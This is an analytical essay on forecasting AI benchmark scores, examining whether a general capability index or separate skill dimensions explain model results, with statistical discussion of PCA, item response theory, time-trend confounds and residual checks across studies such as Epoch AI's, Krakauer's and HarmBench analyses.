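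Uncertainty about the next record is a bigger problem. Epoch AI extends its trend to 3 September 2026 and gets an index value of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 165.3 and a slope of 0.15, that interval would translate into scores from 38% to 70%, even if the forecaster knew the curve perfectly.

Leaving the target benchmark in the index, as the February 2025 backtest may have done with its component, is a bigger problem for the newest models. If only a few benchmarks are hard enough for them, each one has a large effect on their index values. Removing the target avoids this problem but leaves even fewer hard benchmarks to measure them.

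### A benchmark that seemed to beat the index

Small samples can also make a single benchmark look like a better guide than it is. In the comparison with METR's time horizons, the index had an R² of 0.85. This was well above the median for single benchmarks and above the 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, but below the 0.97 for FrontierMath.

Only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, but the small sample alone doesn't explain FrontierMath's high R² of 0.97. With ten models, a standard 95% interval for that R² runs from about 0.87 to 0.99, entirely above 0.85. If the true R² were 0.85, a sample of ten models would give 0.97 or more only about one time in 75.

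But FrontierMath stands out because it had the highest R² among many benchmarks. If 20 benchmarks each had a true R² of 0.85 and were each measured on ten models, the highest measured R² would reach 0.97 nearly a quarter of the time. Assuming 0.85 is generous, since the median was far lower. The index and FrontierMath were also tested on different sets of models. R² depends on how widely the models differ as well as on how good the predictor is, so a fair comparison would test the index on the same ten models as FrontierMath.

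FrontierMath may still predict time horizons unusually well. Both reward long chains of reasoning without mistakes, and a benchmark that shares a second skill with the target, beyond general capability, could predict it better than a general index does. Results from ten models can suggest such an advantage but are too few to establish it.

The same problem arises if you choose between the two forecasting routes by checking which line fits the existing scores better. With ten models, two unrelated quantities will have an R² above 0.40 by chance in one sample out of twenty. With five models, that R² threshold rises to 0.77, and with three it is above 0.99.

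## How many capability dimensions do benchmark scores show?

When a benchmark has few scores, the index is the better default only if no second capability dimension makes that benchmark's scores diverge from those on other benchmarks. The likelihood of such divergence depends partly on how many dimensions benchmark scores have in general. Published studies have found between one and three, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of models, benchmarks and statistical method.

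### How to count dimensions

Most of these counts use principal component analysis (PCA), which starts with a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The analyst then computes the correlation between every pair of columns.

A component is a weighted sum of the rescaled scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary most between models. Each later component has the largest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with all earlier components. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue. With K benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to K, so an eigenvalue of 3 on four benchmarks means that the component accounts for 75% of the variance.

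If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first eigenvalue is

λ₁ = 1 + (K − 1)r.

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 3.7 and explains 92.5% of the variance. Its share is therefore largely another measure of the average correlation.

A component looks like general capability only if its weights are all positive. In the invented table where the best coding models were the worst at vision, a single component explains all the variance in the logits, but its weights are positive for coding and negative for vision.

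When there are few models, even random scores can produce a large first component, because some benchmarks will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis estimates how large a component chance alone would produce. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, then recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this thousands of times. A component counts as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. In Krakauer's data on four benchmarks, the first component has to explain more than 45% of the variance with 22 models, and more than 64% with seven.

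### One large component and a borderline second

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied both methods to the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4.

The second component was only about as large as random data would produce, and the remaining components looked like noise. The second component's largest positive weights were on four agentic benchmarks, including OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment, which is based on a factory-building video game. Its largest negative weights were on two vision benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI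 models.

Tier 4 is the only benchmark listed among the largest weights for both components, so the other six that define the second component must each have a weight of at most 0.19 on the first. The "general" component therefore mostly reflects reasoning, mathematics and coding, and is less informative about computer use and vision.

Data preparation may have affected these results. Burnham kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best score across its reasoning settings. Models with many scores tend to be well-known general-purpose ones, so the eight-score minimum probably removed specialised models that would have made a second dimension easier to see.

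Burnham then filled in each missing score by averaging the logit-transformed scores of the five most similar models that have a score on that benchmark, giving closer matches more weight. If 30 benchmarks passed the filter, a model with eight real scores would have 22 estimated ones.

These estimates follow patterns already in the data, which tends to strengthen the first component. A model that is unusually bad at vision but was never tested on it will get an ordinary vision score. Filling gaps can also exaggerate the second component. If the most similar models to a Claude model are other Claude models, its gaps will be filled with their scores, and the family will look more uniform than it is. For a fair parallel analysis, the random tables would need the same gaps, filled in the same way. Otherwise the threshold is too low, which matters for a component that only just reaches it.

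PCA also has no separate term for measurement error, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. If an awkward answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, PCA can treat the lower scores as a difference in capability. Factor analysis, a related method, gives each benchmark its own error term.

### Why time makes unrelated skills look alike

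Correlations between pairs of benchmarks can be calculated without filling in missing scores. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks (its description of the method gives 15) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Rankings suit this comparison because saturation makes the relationship between two sets of scores nonlinear without changing the order of the models.

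Some of these correlations are calculated from as few as five models. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Taking the median over many pairs reduces this problem but can't remove an error that affects most pairs in the same direction.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose models span many years of releases tend to show higher correlations, because almost any benchmark would rank models released that far apart in the same order. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench only covers models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

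An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that coding and vision are unrelated skills, and that developers improve each by 2 logits a year. Each year they release four models, one for every combination of weak and strong:

| Year | Weak at both | Strong at vision only | Strong at coding only | Strong at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| 2024 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |
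| 2025 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 |

(The first number is the logit of the coding score and the second is the logit of the vision score.)

Within each year, the correlation between coding and vision is exactly zero. Across all twelve models, it is 0.73, and the first principal component explains 86% of the variance, with equal positive weights on both skills. The rank correlation is 0.74, almost the same as Epoch AI's median of 0.73. Benchmarks that measure unrelated skills could therefore produce a median like Epoch AI's, though this example doesn't show that real benchmarks do measure unrelated skills.

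Parallel analysis doesn't detect the problem because shuffling the scores removes the time trend along with every other pattern in them. The first component here passes the test because it explains more than about 79% of the variance, which is the threshold for twelve models and two benchmarks.

Economists have found the same problem in data that drift over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few components can explain nearly all the variance of such series even if the series are unrelated. In the simplest case, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first component explains 61% of the variance. Their follow-up, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024), describes how the economist Harald Uhlig once generated unrelated series that drifted about as much as real economic data. The components explained so much of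 the variance that he first suspected a bug in his code.

Onatski and Wang advise researchers to repeat the analysis on changes from one period to the next. For AI benchmarks, an analyst can subtract the time trend or compare only models released close together, and Krakauer did both.

### Did general capability rise and fall?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 22 models had complete results on a set of four older benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test). Divided by release date, these models gave the following results:

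| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% coincides with the first reasoning models, but it is based on only four models. With random numbers for four models and four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the result suggestive.

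Krakauer relies more on a set of five benchmarks that also includes GPQA Diamond. In that set, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which have seven models each. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers' growing specialisation and argues that a time trend can't explain it, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so the time trend probably raised the first component's share more in the earlier period.

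Chance could also explain the drop. The two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.89 and 0.72. For a single pair of benchmarks measured on seven models each time, that difference is less than one standard error. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the error only somewhat, because all the pairs use the same models. Saturation may also have contributed. By 2024 the best models scored near the maximum on GSM8K, where small differences in score are mostly noise, and noise lowers correlations.

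The detrended result is more informative. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on the deviations from those lines. Over the 19 models with all five scores, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which was still far above the level for shuffled data. So models that were above the trend on one of these benchmarks were usually above it on the others too. The 77% may be somewhat too high, because if scores follow an S-curve, subtracting a straight line leaves a bend that the benchmarks share. It may also be too low, because if a single ability did drive the trend, removing the trend discards evidence for that ability.

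Parallel analysis found no second component in any of Krakauer's seven tests, but in six of them it couldn't have found one. The method counts a second component only if it is larger than the second component in random data, even when the first has already taken most of the variance. In the full five-benchmark data, the first eigenvalue is 4.50 out of a total of 5, so the other four add up to 0.50, but the second alone would need to exceed 1.48 to count.

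Krakauer also examined the correlations that remain after removing the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, which Krakauer interprets as models gaining one skill at the expense of another. Most of this pattern is an arithmetic effect of removing the component. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores add up to about zero. The leftover correlations then average about −0.25 even for pure noise, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

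The positive leftover correlations are harder to dismiss. They were 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. These could be a sign of two groups of skills beneath the general one, but the data cover only 19 models and five benchmarks.

### Whether more benchmarks would reveal more dimensions

The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for rating the abilities that tasks demand, argues that factor analysis and PCA make capability look simpler than it is because they only detect abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model has a skill, or none does, that skill explains no variance and can't appear as a dimension. The number of dimensions found also depends on when researchers collect the data, because new models keep replacing old ones.

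They also object that the benchmarks are too few and too similar. Researchers spent decades assembling varied tests of human intelligence, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. They point to conflicting results. One study found three factors, another found one, and Burnham's found two components. They describe Burnham's benchmarks as mostly reasoning and mathematics.

That description is only partly fair, since Burnham's collection also included computer use, video understanding and games. But these less typical benchmarks produced the second component, which supports the team's broader point. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reaches a similar view from data on 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and the paper treats this partly as a sign that many benchmarks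 measure the same thing. Zhu found three factors in data from the same source, Artificial Analysis, so the number of factors also depends on the method.

A much larger collection of scores also shows few dimensions. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. They kept only one setting per model and one version of each benchmark, because near-copies would make the data look simpler. They then hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were most accurate when they described each model with two numbers. In the largest blocks of the table with no missing scores, two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models.

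But two numbers per model don't necessarily mean two capability dimensions. The index formula multiplies out to α_b × C_m − α_b × D_b. This already gives a matrix of rank 2, because the constant in front of the difficulty term counts as a second number for every model. A single capability dimension would therefore show up as two unless the method first subtracts each benchmark's average. The check on complete blocks is less open to this objection because it concerns differences between models, although the 90% figure covers both factors together.

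Sparse data can also hide dimensions. Three-quarters of the table is empty, so adding a third factor might make the recovered scores worse even if the factor is real, because the extra parameters would mostly fit noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that, although there are 133 benchmarks, the scores are concentrated in mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and knowledge.

Models can have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others, although the ADeLe Team consider these two beliefs inconsistent. In the first invented table, Model D scored 95% on one vision benchmark and 50% on one coding benchmark only because the coding benchmark was harder. Several dimensions are needed to explain the scores only when models are uneven in different ways.

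Missing a skill that every model already has does little harm to a forecast, because that skill no longer separates one model from another. Missing a skill that no model has yet is a bigger problem. While every model scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark could add almost nothing to a count of dimensions. Any special ability it requires would have shown up in the scores only once some models began to succeed.

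### One deep ability or many raised together

Burnham describes two possible reasons why scores on such different benchmarks rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and scores rise together because developers improve them all for customers who want models that can do many things. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early language models fit the deep world because training on general web text made them better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

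We can't easily tell from past scores whether we are in the deep world or the contingent world. In the deep world, the index formula holds with the same capability C for every benchmark, while in the contingent world a separate skill for each kind of task replaces C. If developers raise all these skills by 14 index points a year, a single C describes the scores just as well. To tell the worlds apart, we would need scores from a period in which developers worked hard on some skills and neglected others.

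The forecasts differ as soon as that happens. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two skills, and developers shift effort so that one rises by 20 points in a year and the other by 8. The index still rises by 14, so its trend doesn't show the split. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a current score of 50%, the index forecasts 89% next year. The actual score will be only 77% if the benchmark depends on the skill that rose by 8 points, and 95% if it depends on the other. In the deep world such a split couldn't happen, because work on either skill would raise both.

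The two worlds also imply different forecasts for benchmarks that developers ignore. If capability is deep, scores on these benchmarks should rise with the index, but if it is contingent, they may stall until someone trains for that kind of task. Burnham expects broad progress to continue even in a contingent world, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

Burnham considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was borderline, and partial transfer between skills would produce the same pattern.

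Burnham suggests that a better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers couldn't have trained for. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close. Models must find the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps the game's identity secret to make targeted training harder. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved on these puzzles, although developers probably didn't train them on that game. On MirrorCode, a test of building large programs from scratch, models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

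Both results are evidence against the extreme contingent view, in which nothing transfers from one task to another. However, a variant of a known game and a rare programming language are still close to things models have practised. Epoch AI still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question. One possible deep factor it mentions is the length of text over which a model can reason coherently.

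## How can one check a benchmark before forecasting on it?

A forecaster can check whether a benchmark's items all measure the same thing and whether its total score moves with the index. These two checks are easy to confuse. Both can help, because knowing how many dimensions benchmark scores have in general doesn't tell a forecaster whether a particular benchmark will follow the index.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about law and half about chemistry. If models improve at both subjects at the usual pace, the total score will follow the index, and an index-based forecast would work even though the benchmark is a mixture. Another benchmark might consist entirely of photographs that a model has to place on a map. Its items could all depend on a single visual skill, but if nothing else in the index depends on that skill, developers can improve it without raising the index. An index-based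 forecast could then fail badly.

Whether an index-based forecast is safe therefore depends on the benchmark's relationship with the index. Testing the items is still worthwhile, because the abilities that a benchmark mixes can later start to improve at different rates. If developers start to train heavily on chemistry, the chemistry scores will rise faster, but the law scores may not.

### What item response theory measures

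Epoch AI's index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, but the original version works with single questions. It needs a table with one row per model and one column per item, where 1 means that the model passed and 0 that it failed. The usual formula is

P(model i passes item j) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)).

This is the index formula with an item in place of a benchmark. θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is the slope, called the item's discrimination. Some versions add a lower limit, because even a very weak model sometimes guesses correctly.

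With two abilities, the formula becomes

logit(P) = a_j1 θ_i1 + a_j2 θ_i2 − d_j,

where a_j1 and a_j2 are the item's loadings on the two abilities and d_j combines its difficulties. An analyst can let every item load on every ability and see what pattern emerges, or decide in advance which items belong to which ability. The second approach, called confirmatory, gives a sharper test because the grouping can turn out to be wrong.

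### How difficulty can look like a second skill

In a hypothetical group of 100 models that differ in only one ability, 90 pass two easy items, and the best 10 also pass two hard ones. One number per model explains every answer.

With ordinary correlations, the same data appear to have two dimensions. The two easy items correlate perfectly, and so do the two hard ones, but an easy item and a hard item have a correlation of only 0.11 because 80 of the models pass the easy one and fail the hard one. Principal component analysis of the four items gives eigenvalues of 2.22 and 1.78. The second component has positive weights on the easy items and negative weights on the hard ones, and it accounts for 44% of the variance. It would easily pass parallel analysis, which compares eigenvalues with those of shuffled data, even though the data contain only one ability.

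Item response theory avoids this mistake by estimating each item's difficulty along with the abilities, so a gap in difficulty alone doesn't require another dimension. Another remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each pass or fail as the result of a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the correlation between the hidden scales. In the four-item example, this correlation would be 1 for every pair of items.

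### Testing whether one ability is enough

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, show how much a simple eigenvalue count can overstate the number of dimensions. They computed an "effective dimensionality" for 22 benchmarks,

ED = 1 / Σλ_k²,

where λ_k is the share of the variance that component k explains. If one component explains everything, ED is 1, and if K components explain equal shares, it is K. The four items above have an ED of 1.98.

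When Sha and Zhao simulated pass/fail data with a known number of abilities, ED came out 1.5 to 8 times too high, and the error was larger when there were few abilities. BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29, the second highest of their 22 datasets after another version of the same benchmark. Only eight of its components were larger than shuffled data would produce. When they split the models into random halves, only one component clearly appeared in both halves, and a second marginally did.

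The number of dimensions measured also depends on the number of models. BigCodeBench's ED fell from 29 with 153 models to 7 with ten. Subtracting each item's average leaves at most nine dimensions among ten models, so an ED of 7 is not far below what pure noise would give.

Sha and Zhao also warn against using category averages instead of individual items. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software tools correctly, the second component explained 26% of the variance across category scores but only 5% across items, probably because a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one when each has a single score. Averaging can also hide dimensions. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had an ED of 6.8 across items but only 1.1 across its 14 subjects, because averages smooth out differences specific to single questions.

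(The paper's exact figures deserve some caution. It gives the first component's share on SWE-bench Verified as 34% in one place and 50.5% in another, and several of its references have placeholder numbers.)

Another test is to check whether results on different items remain correlated after accounting for a single ability. If one ability explains the answers, two models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, and among such models, passing one item should not help predict passing another. The analyst subtracts the pass probability predicted from that ability from each actual result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), then correlates the differences between items. A cluster of items with positively correlated differences may require a second skill, but the items may also share a text passage, an answer format or a faulty grader.

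With few models, many of these correlations arise by chance. A test of 398 items has about 79,000 pairs, so around 4,000 would be significant at the 5% level even if the test measured only one ability. The analyst should look for clusters of items that make sense together, or check whether the same pairs are correlated in another sample of models.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures, from a single general ability to combinations of a general ability and separate abilities for each benchmark. Some items stayed correlated under every structure. Many of the models were fine-tuned or merged versions of a few originals, so the number of independent models was far below 4,000.

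The study also shows that a close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. The most flexible structure best fit the correlations used to estimate it, but on answers that the researchers had held back, it gave a passed item a higher probability than a failed one only 77% of the time. The figure was 90% for a single general ability and 95% for a general ability with an independent addition for each benchmark. Flexible structures also fit well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random. A forecaster should therefore judge extra abilities mainly by whether they improve predictions of held-back answers.

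### HarmBench, where one ability is too few

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. Their table had 81 models and 398 items. 199 items are direct requests for something harmful, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

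Several eigenvalues exceeded those of random data with the same pass rates. A single ability could still explain this, because items of very different difficulty can produce the same result. Stewart and colleagues treat the eigenvalue comparison as a screening check and rely mainly on held-out answers. They hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

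They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. Turning the log-loss back into a probability makes it easier to read:

| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, with a lower limit | 0.322 | 72% |
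| Two to ten abilities, items not grouped in advance | about 0.28 | about 75% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The standard one-ability model's 0.470 is a poor baseline. A simpler one-ability model, which gives every item the same discrimination, reached 0.330, so something probably went wrong in fitting the standard one. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, in which the three-ability model did better on all five splits.

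Much of that gain seems to come from the copyright items. Reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorised it, while the other items depend more on whether the model declines the request. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from scenarios lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome by about one percentage point. The separation is consistent, but a forecaster could probably ignore it.

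Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated tendency to refuse. If only that tendency mattered, these models should pass each item equally often. They found significant differences on 13 items when they matched models on the whole benchmark, but on only one item when they matched them separately for each type of request. Mixing different behaviours in one score may therefore have created most of the apparent differences between developers. However, there were only 11 Anthropic models, spread over three ability bands, and matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers.

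HarmBench clearly mixes behaviours, but Stewart and colleagues didn't compare it with a capability index. I expect HarmBench scores to be weakly related to such an index, because developers can change how often a model refuses without changing what it can do.

### MMLU, where two abilities advance together

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined a benchmark that mixes very strongly correlated abilities. They used the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 MMLU questions to estimate two abilities for each model, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else. MMLU's designers had already divided its subjects this way, so the researchers couldn't choose a grouping to suit the result.

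The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but using both still predicted held-out answers better than using one. The total gain in log-loss was 243.6 over about 704,000 answers, far more than chance would explain, at least if the answers are independent. The gain per answer was only 0.00035, while the gain from using three abilities on HarmBench was 0.064 per answer, nearly 200 times as large. With enough data, a test can detect a second dimension that is much too small to affect a forecast.

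Even with a correlation of 0.965, a model's STEM ability typically differs by about a quarter of a standard deviation from what its other ability predicts. For Qwen2-72B, which Paquin and Jain count among the models tuned for reasoning, STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than the other ability. If future models resemble Qwen2-72B more than the average of the 1,000 models, scores on the two halves of MMLU could diverge. Paquin and Jain leave open whether their results extend to closed frontier models.

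Results are similar for narrower subjects. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) correlated the scores of 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects and found a median correlation of 0.916, ranging from 0.489 to 0.991. Some of the low values probably reflect noise, since the shortest subject has only 91 questions. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because about 98% of the models are community variants of other models.

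Individual MMLU questions look much less uniform. Paquin and Jain compared three model families (Mixtral, Solar and Yi) with Llama models of the same overall ability, and 30% to 45% of the questions showed a moderate or large difference. These differences must roughly cancel in the total score, because the comparison matches models on overall ability.

For the same reason, item-level tests can't show whether a benchmark follows the index. If Yi models did better than expected on every MMLU question, the matching would treat this as higher ability and flag no questions. Only a comparison with other benchmarks could reveal the discrepancy.

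### Checking the score against the index

One can start by removing the target benchmark from the data and refitting the index without it. An average of K unrelated benchmarks has a correlation of 1/√K with each of them, just because each is part of the average. With 59 benchmarks that is only 0.13, but it rises to 0.5 if only four are hard enough to distinguish the newest models. One should also remove benchmarks closely related to the target, since a check on FrontierMath Tier 4 means little if the index still contains Tiers 1 to 3.

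The next step is to fit the benchmark's curve against the new index values, predicting each model's score from a curve fitted only to the other models. Including a model in the fit pulls the curve towards that model's score. With five models and a straight line in logits, this makes the residuals nearly a quarter too small on average.

The residuals should also be in logits, because beating a prediction by five percentage points is minor when the prediction is 50% but remarkable when it is 94%. Scores very close to 0% or 100% are better left out or given little weight.

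The next step is to compare the residuals across developers, types of model and release dates. The type of model can matter as much as the developer. Hardy and colleagues split scores on each Open LLM Leaderboard benchmark into a part explained by a general ability and a part specific to that benchmark. For IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the specific part hardly depended on model size but was much higher in instruction-tuned models. An index-based forecast of a new model's IFEval score could therefore be wrong because its developer tuned it differently.

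Finally, one can repeat the check on models released within a few months of each other. If the index predicts the benchmark across years but not within a year, the correlation may come entirely from a shared trend over time, as it did for coding and vision in the earlier invented example.

For this last step, a forecaster should check whether the slope and the size of the residuals stay the same within the narrow window. The correlation is a poor measure here because it falls when the models become more alike, even if the relationship stays the same. Suppose a benchmark's score rises by 0.15 logits per index point, with noise of 0.3 logits. If the models' index values have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between index and logit is 0.98. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 0.83, and with 1.2 points, which is typical of record-setting models around their trend, it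 is 0.51.

The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao report that MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 across 188 better-known ones. They attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes, although the correlation among the 188 models remained negative after they controlled for size. Checking a benchmark on several thousand small models may therefore give the wrong answer for a forecast about frontier models.

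### What the SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench residuals show

The clearest published example comes from Ho and colleagues, who found opposite patterns on these two benchmarks, with Claude models ahead of their predictions on coding and Gemini models ahead on images. If the index had underrated Claude models, they would have beaten their predictions on both benchmarks. A difference between coding and image understanding therefore explains the pattern better than an error in the index values.

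However, Ho and colleagues kept both benchmarks in the index when they computed the residuals, which probably made the residuals too small. Many of their scores also come from outside sources that run different models with different software, so some residuals may reflect the setup. In another analysis, they used SWE-bench Verified alone to predict METR's time horizons for models held out of the fit. It did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks are mostly about software.

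Release dates complicate the comparison further. Of the two models that Ho and colleagues name for SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash came out in early 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. The gap in scores might reflect Anthropic's focus on coding, or all developers might have worked harder on coding agents in the months between the releases.

Sha and Zhao's results make the second explanation plausible. They analysed which of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems each of 134 agents (models combined with the software that runs them) had solved. The first component was almost identical to the overall solve rate. The second distinguished agents from before 2025 from later ones. If you picked one agent from each period at random, their scores on this component would put them in the right order 97% of the time. So newer agents solve a different mix of problems from older agents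 with the same total score.

The analysis shows that something other than overall success changed over time, which is a good reason to check the residuals for drift. It covered only SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't show that the total score has moved away from the index.

### Why drift matters more than a constant gap

A constant gap between developers is fairly easy to handle. If Claude models always score 0.5 logits above the curve on a benchmark, a forecaster can add 0.5 logits to the prediction for a future Claude model. A forecaster who overlooks the gap will be wrong by 0.5 logits, or about 12 percentage points near a score of 50%, and the error in logits will be the same in three years as it is today.

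Drift makes the forecast worse the further ahead it goes. If the residuals rise by 0.5 logits a year and the forecast doesn't allow for it, the error near 50% is 12 points after one year, 23 after two and 32 after three. The record's residual can also drift when each developer's residual is constant, for example if OpenAI set the early records on the benchmark and Anthropic, with a different residual, sets the later ones.

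Plotting the residuals against release date is a natural way to look for drift, but it tends to miss most of it, because the fitted curve has already absorbed much of any steady change. It is better to estimate both effects together:

logit(score) = α(C − D) + δt,

where t is the release date and δ is the yearly change in score at a fixed index value. The standard error of δ is

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × (1 − r²)),

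where σ is the noise in logits and r is the correlation between index value and release date among the tested models. If newer models are always better, r is close to 1 and the data can't separate drift from capability.

In the earlier example of five models released over one year, r² is about 0.8 and the standard error is 0.84 logits a year. With so few models, the drift would have to exceed 3.6 logits a year to be significant at the 5% level. Direct extrapolation becomes the better method at a steady drift of about 2.8, so this test could easily miss drift large enough to change which method the forecaster should use.

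### What a few models can reveal

Differences between developers are also hard to detect. Suppose that four models from each of two developers have taken the benchmark, and that their residuals have a noise of 0.3 logits. The standard error of the difference between the developers' averages is

0.3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.21.

With eight models, a difference must be at least 2.45 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. That is 0.52 logits, or 13 percentage points near a score of 50%.

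A true gap of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. The next table also gives the true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Models per developer | Smallest significant difference | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 logits (13 points) | 0.72 logits (17 points) |
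| 8 | 0.32 logits (8 points) | 0.45 logits (11 points) |
| 20 | 0.19 logits (5 points) | 0.27 logits (7 points) |

Assuming noise of only 0.3 logits is optimistic for a short benchmark. On a 50-item test, chance alone produces almost that much noise when the score is near 50%, and differences in prompts or tools add more. The calculation also treats the curve and the index values as known.

A clean result on so few models is therefore weak evidence that one dimension is enough. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the two developers differ by 0.5 logits or not at all. The test would come out clean 95% of the time if there were no gap and about half the time if there were one. A clean result would then lower the forecaster's probability of a gap only from one half to about one third.

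A significant result can also arise by chance. A forecaster who tries ten unrelated comparisons, such as by developer, model size, reasoning or openness, has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference where none exists. Writing down the expected pattern before looking at the residuals helps guard against this.

### When there are too few scores to check

A benchmark's tasks give some clues about which skills matter. A forecaster can check whether they require images, long documents, outside tools or many steps, and whether several benchmarks in the index require the same things. If a benchmark requires models to read maps and the index contains almost no vision tests, the index is a doubtful guide to that benchmark, even if a handful of residuals are small.

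Topic labels can give a wrong idea of how varied a benchmark's tasks are. Sha and Zhao found that 100 BigCodeBench tasks using a single programming library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, compared with about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. Library, difficulty and solution length together explained only about a tenth of the variation in how strongly tasks correlated. Reading the tasks is more useful for spotting an obvious missing skill than for predicting small differences between models.

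Faulty items are worth looking for at the same time, because a wrong answer key can look like a separate skill. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a method for tests with few models and many items. If all items depend on one ability, models that do better on one item should tend to do better on the others. The method measures how well each item predicts every other item under that assumption, counts the result as negative if models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other, and averages the results for each item. Reviewers then start with the items with the lowest averages. They have to read each item before removing it, because a low average can also mean that the item tests something else.

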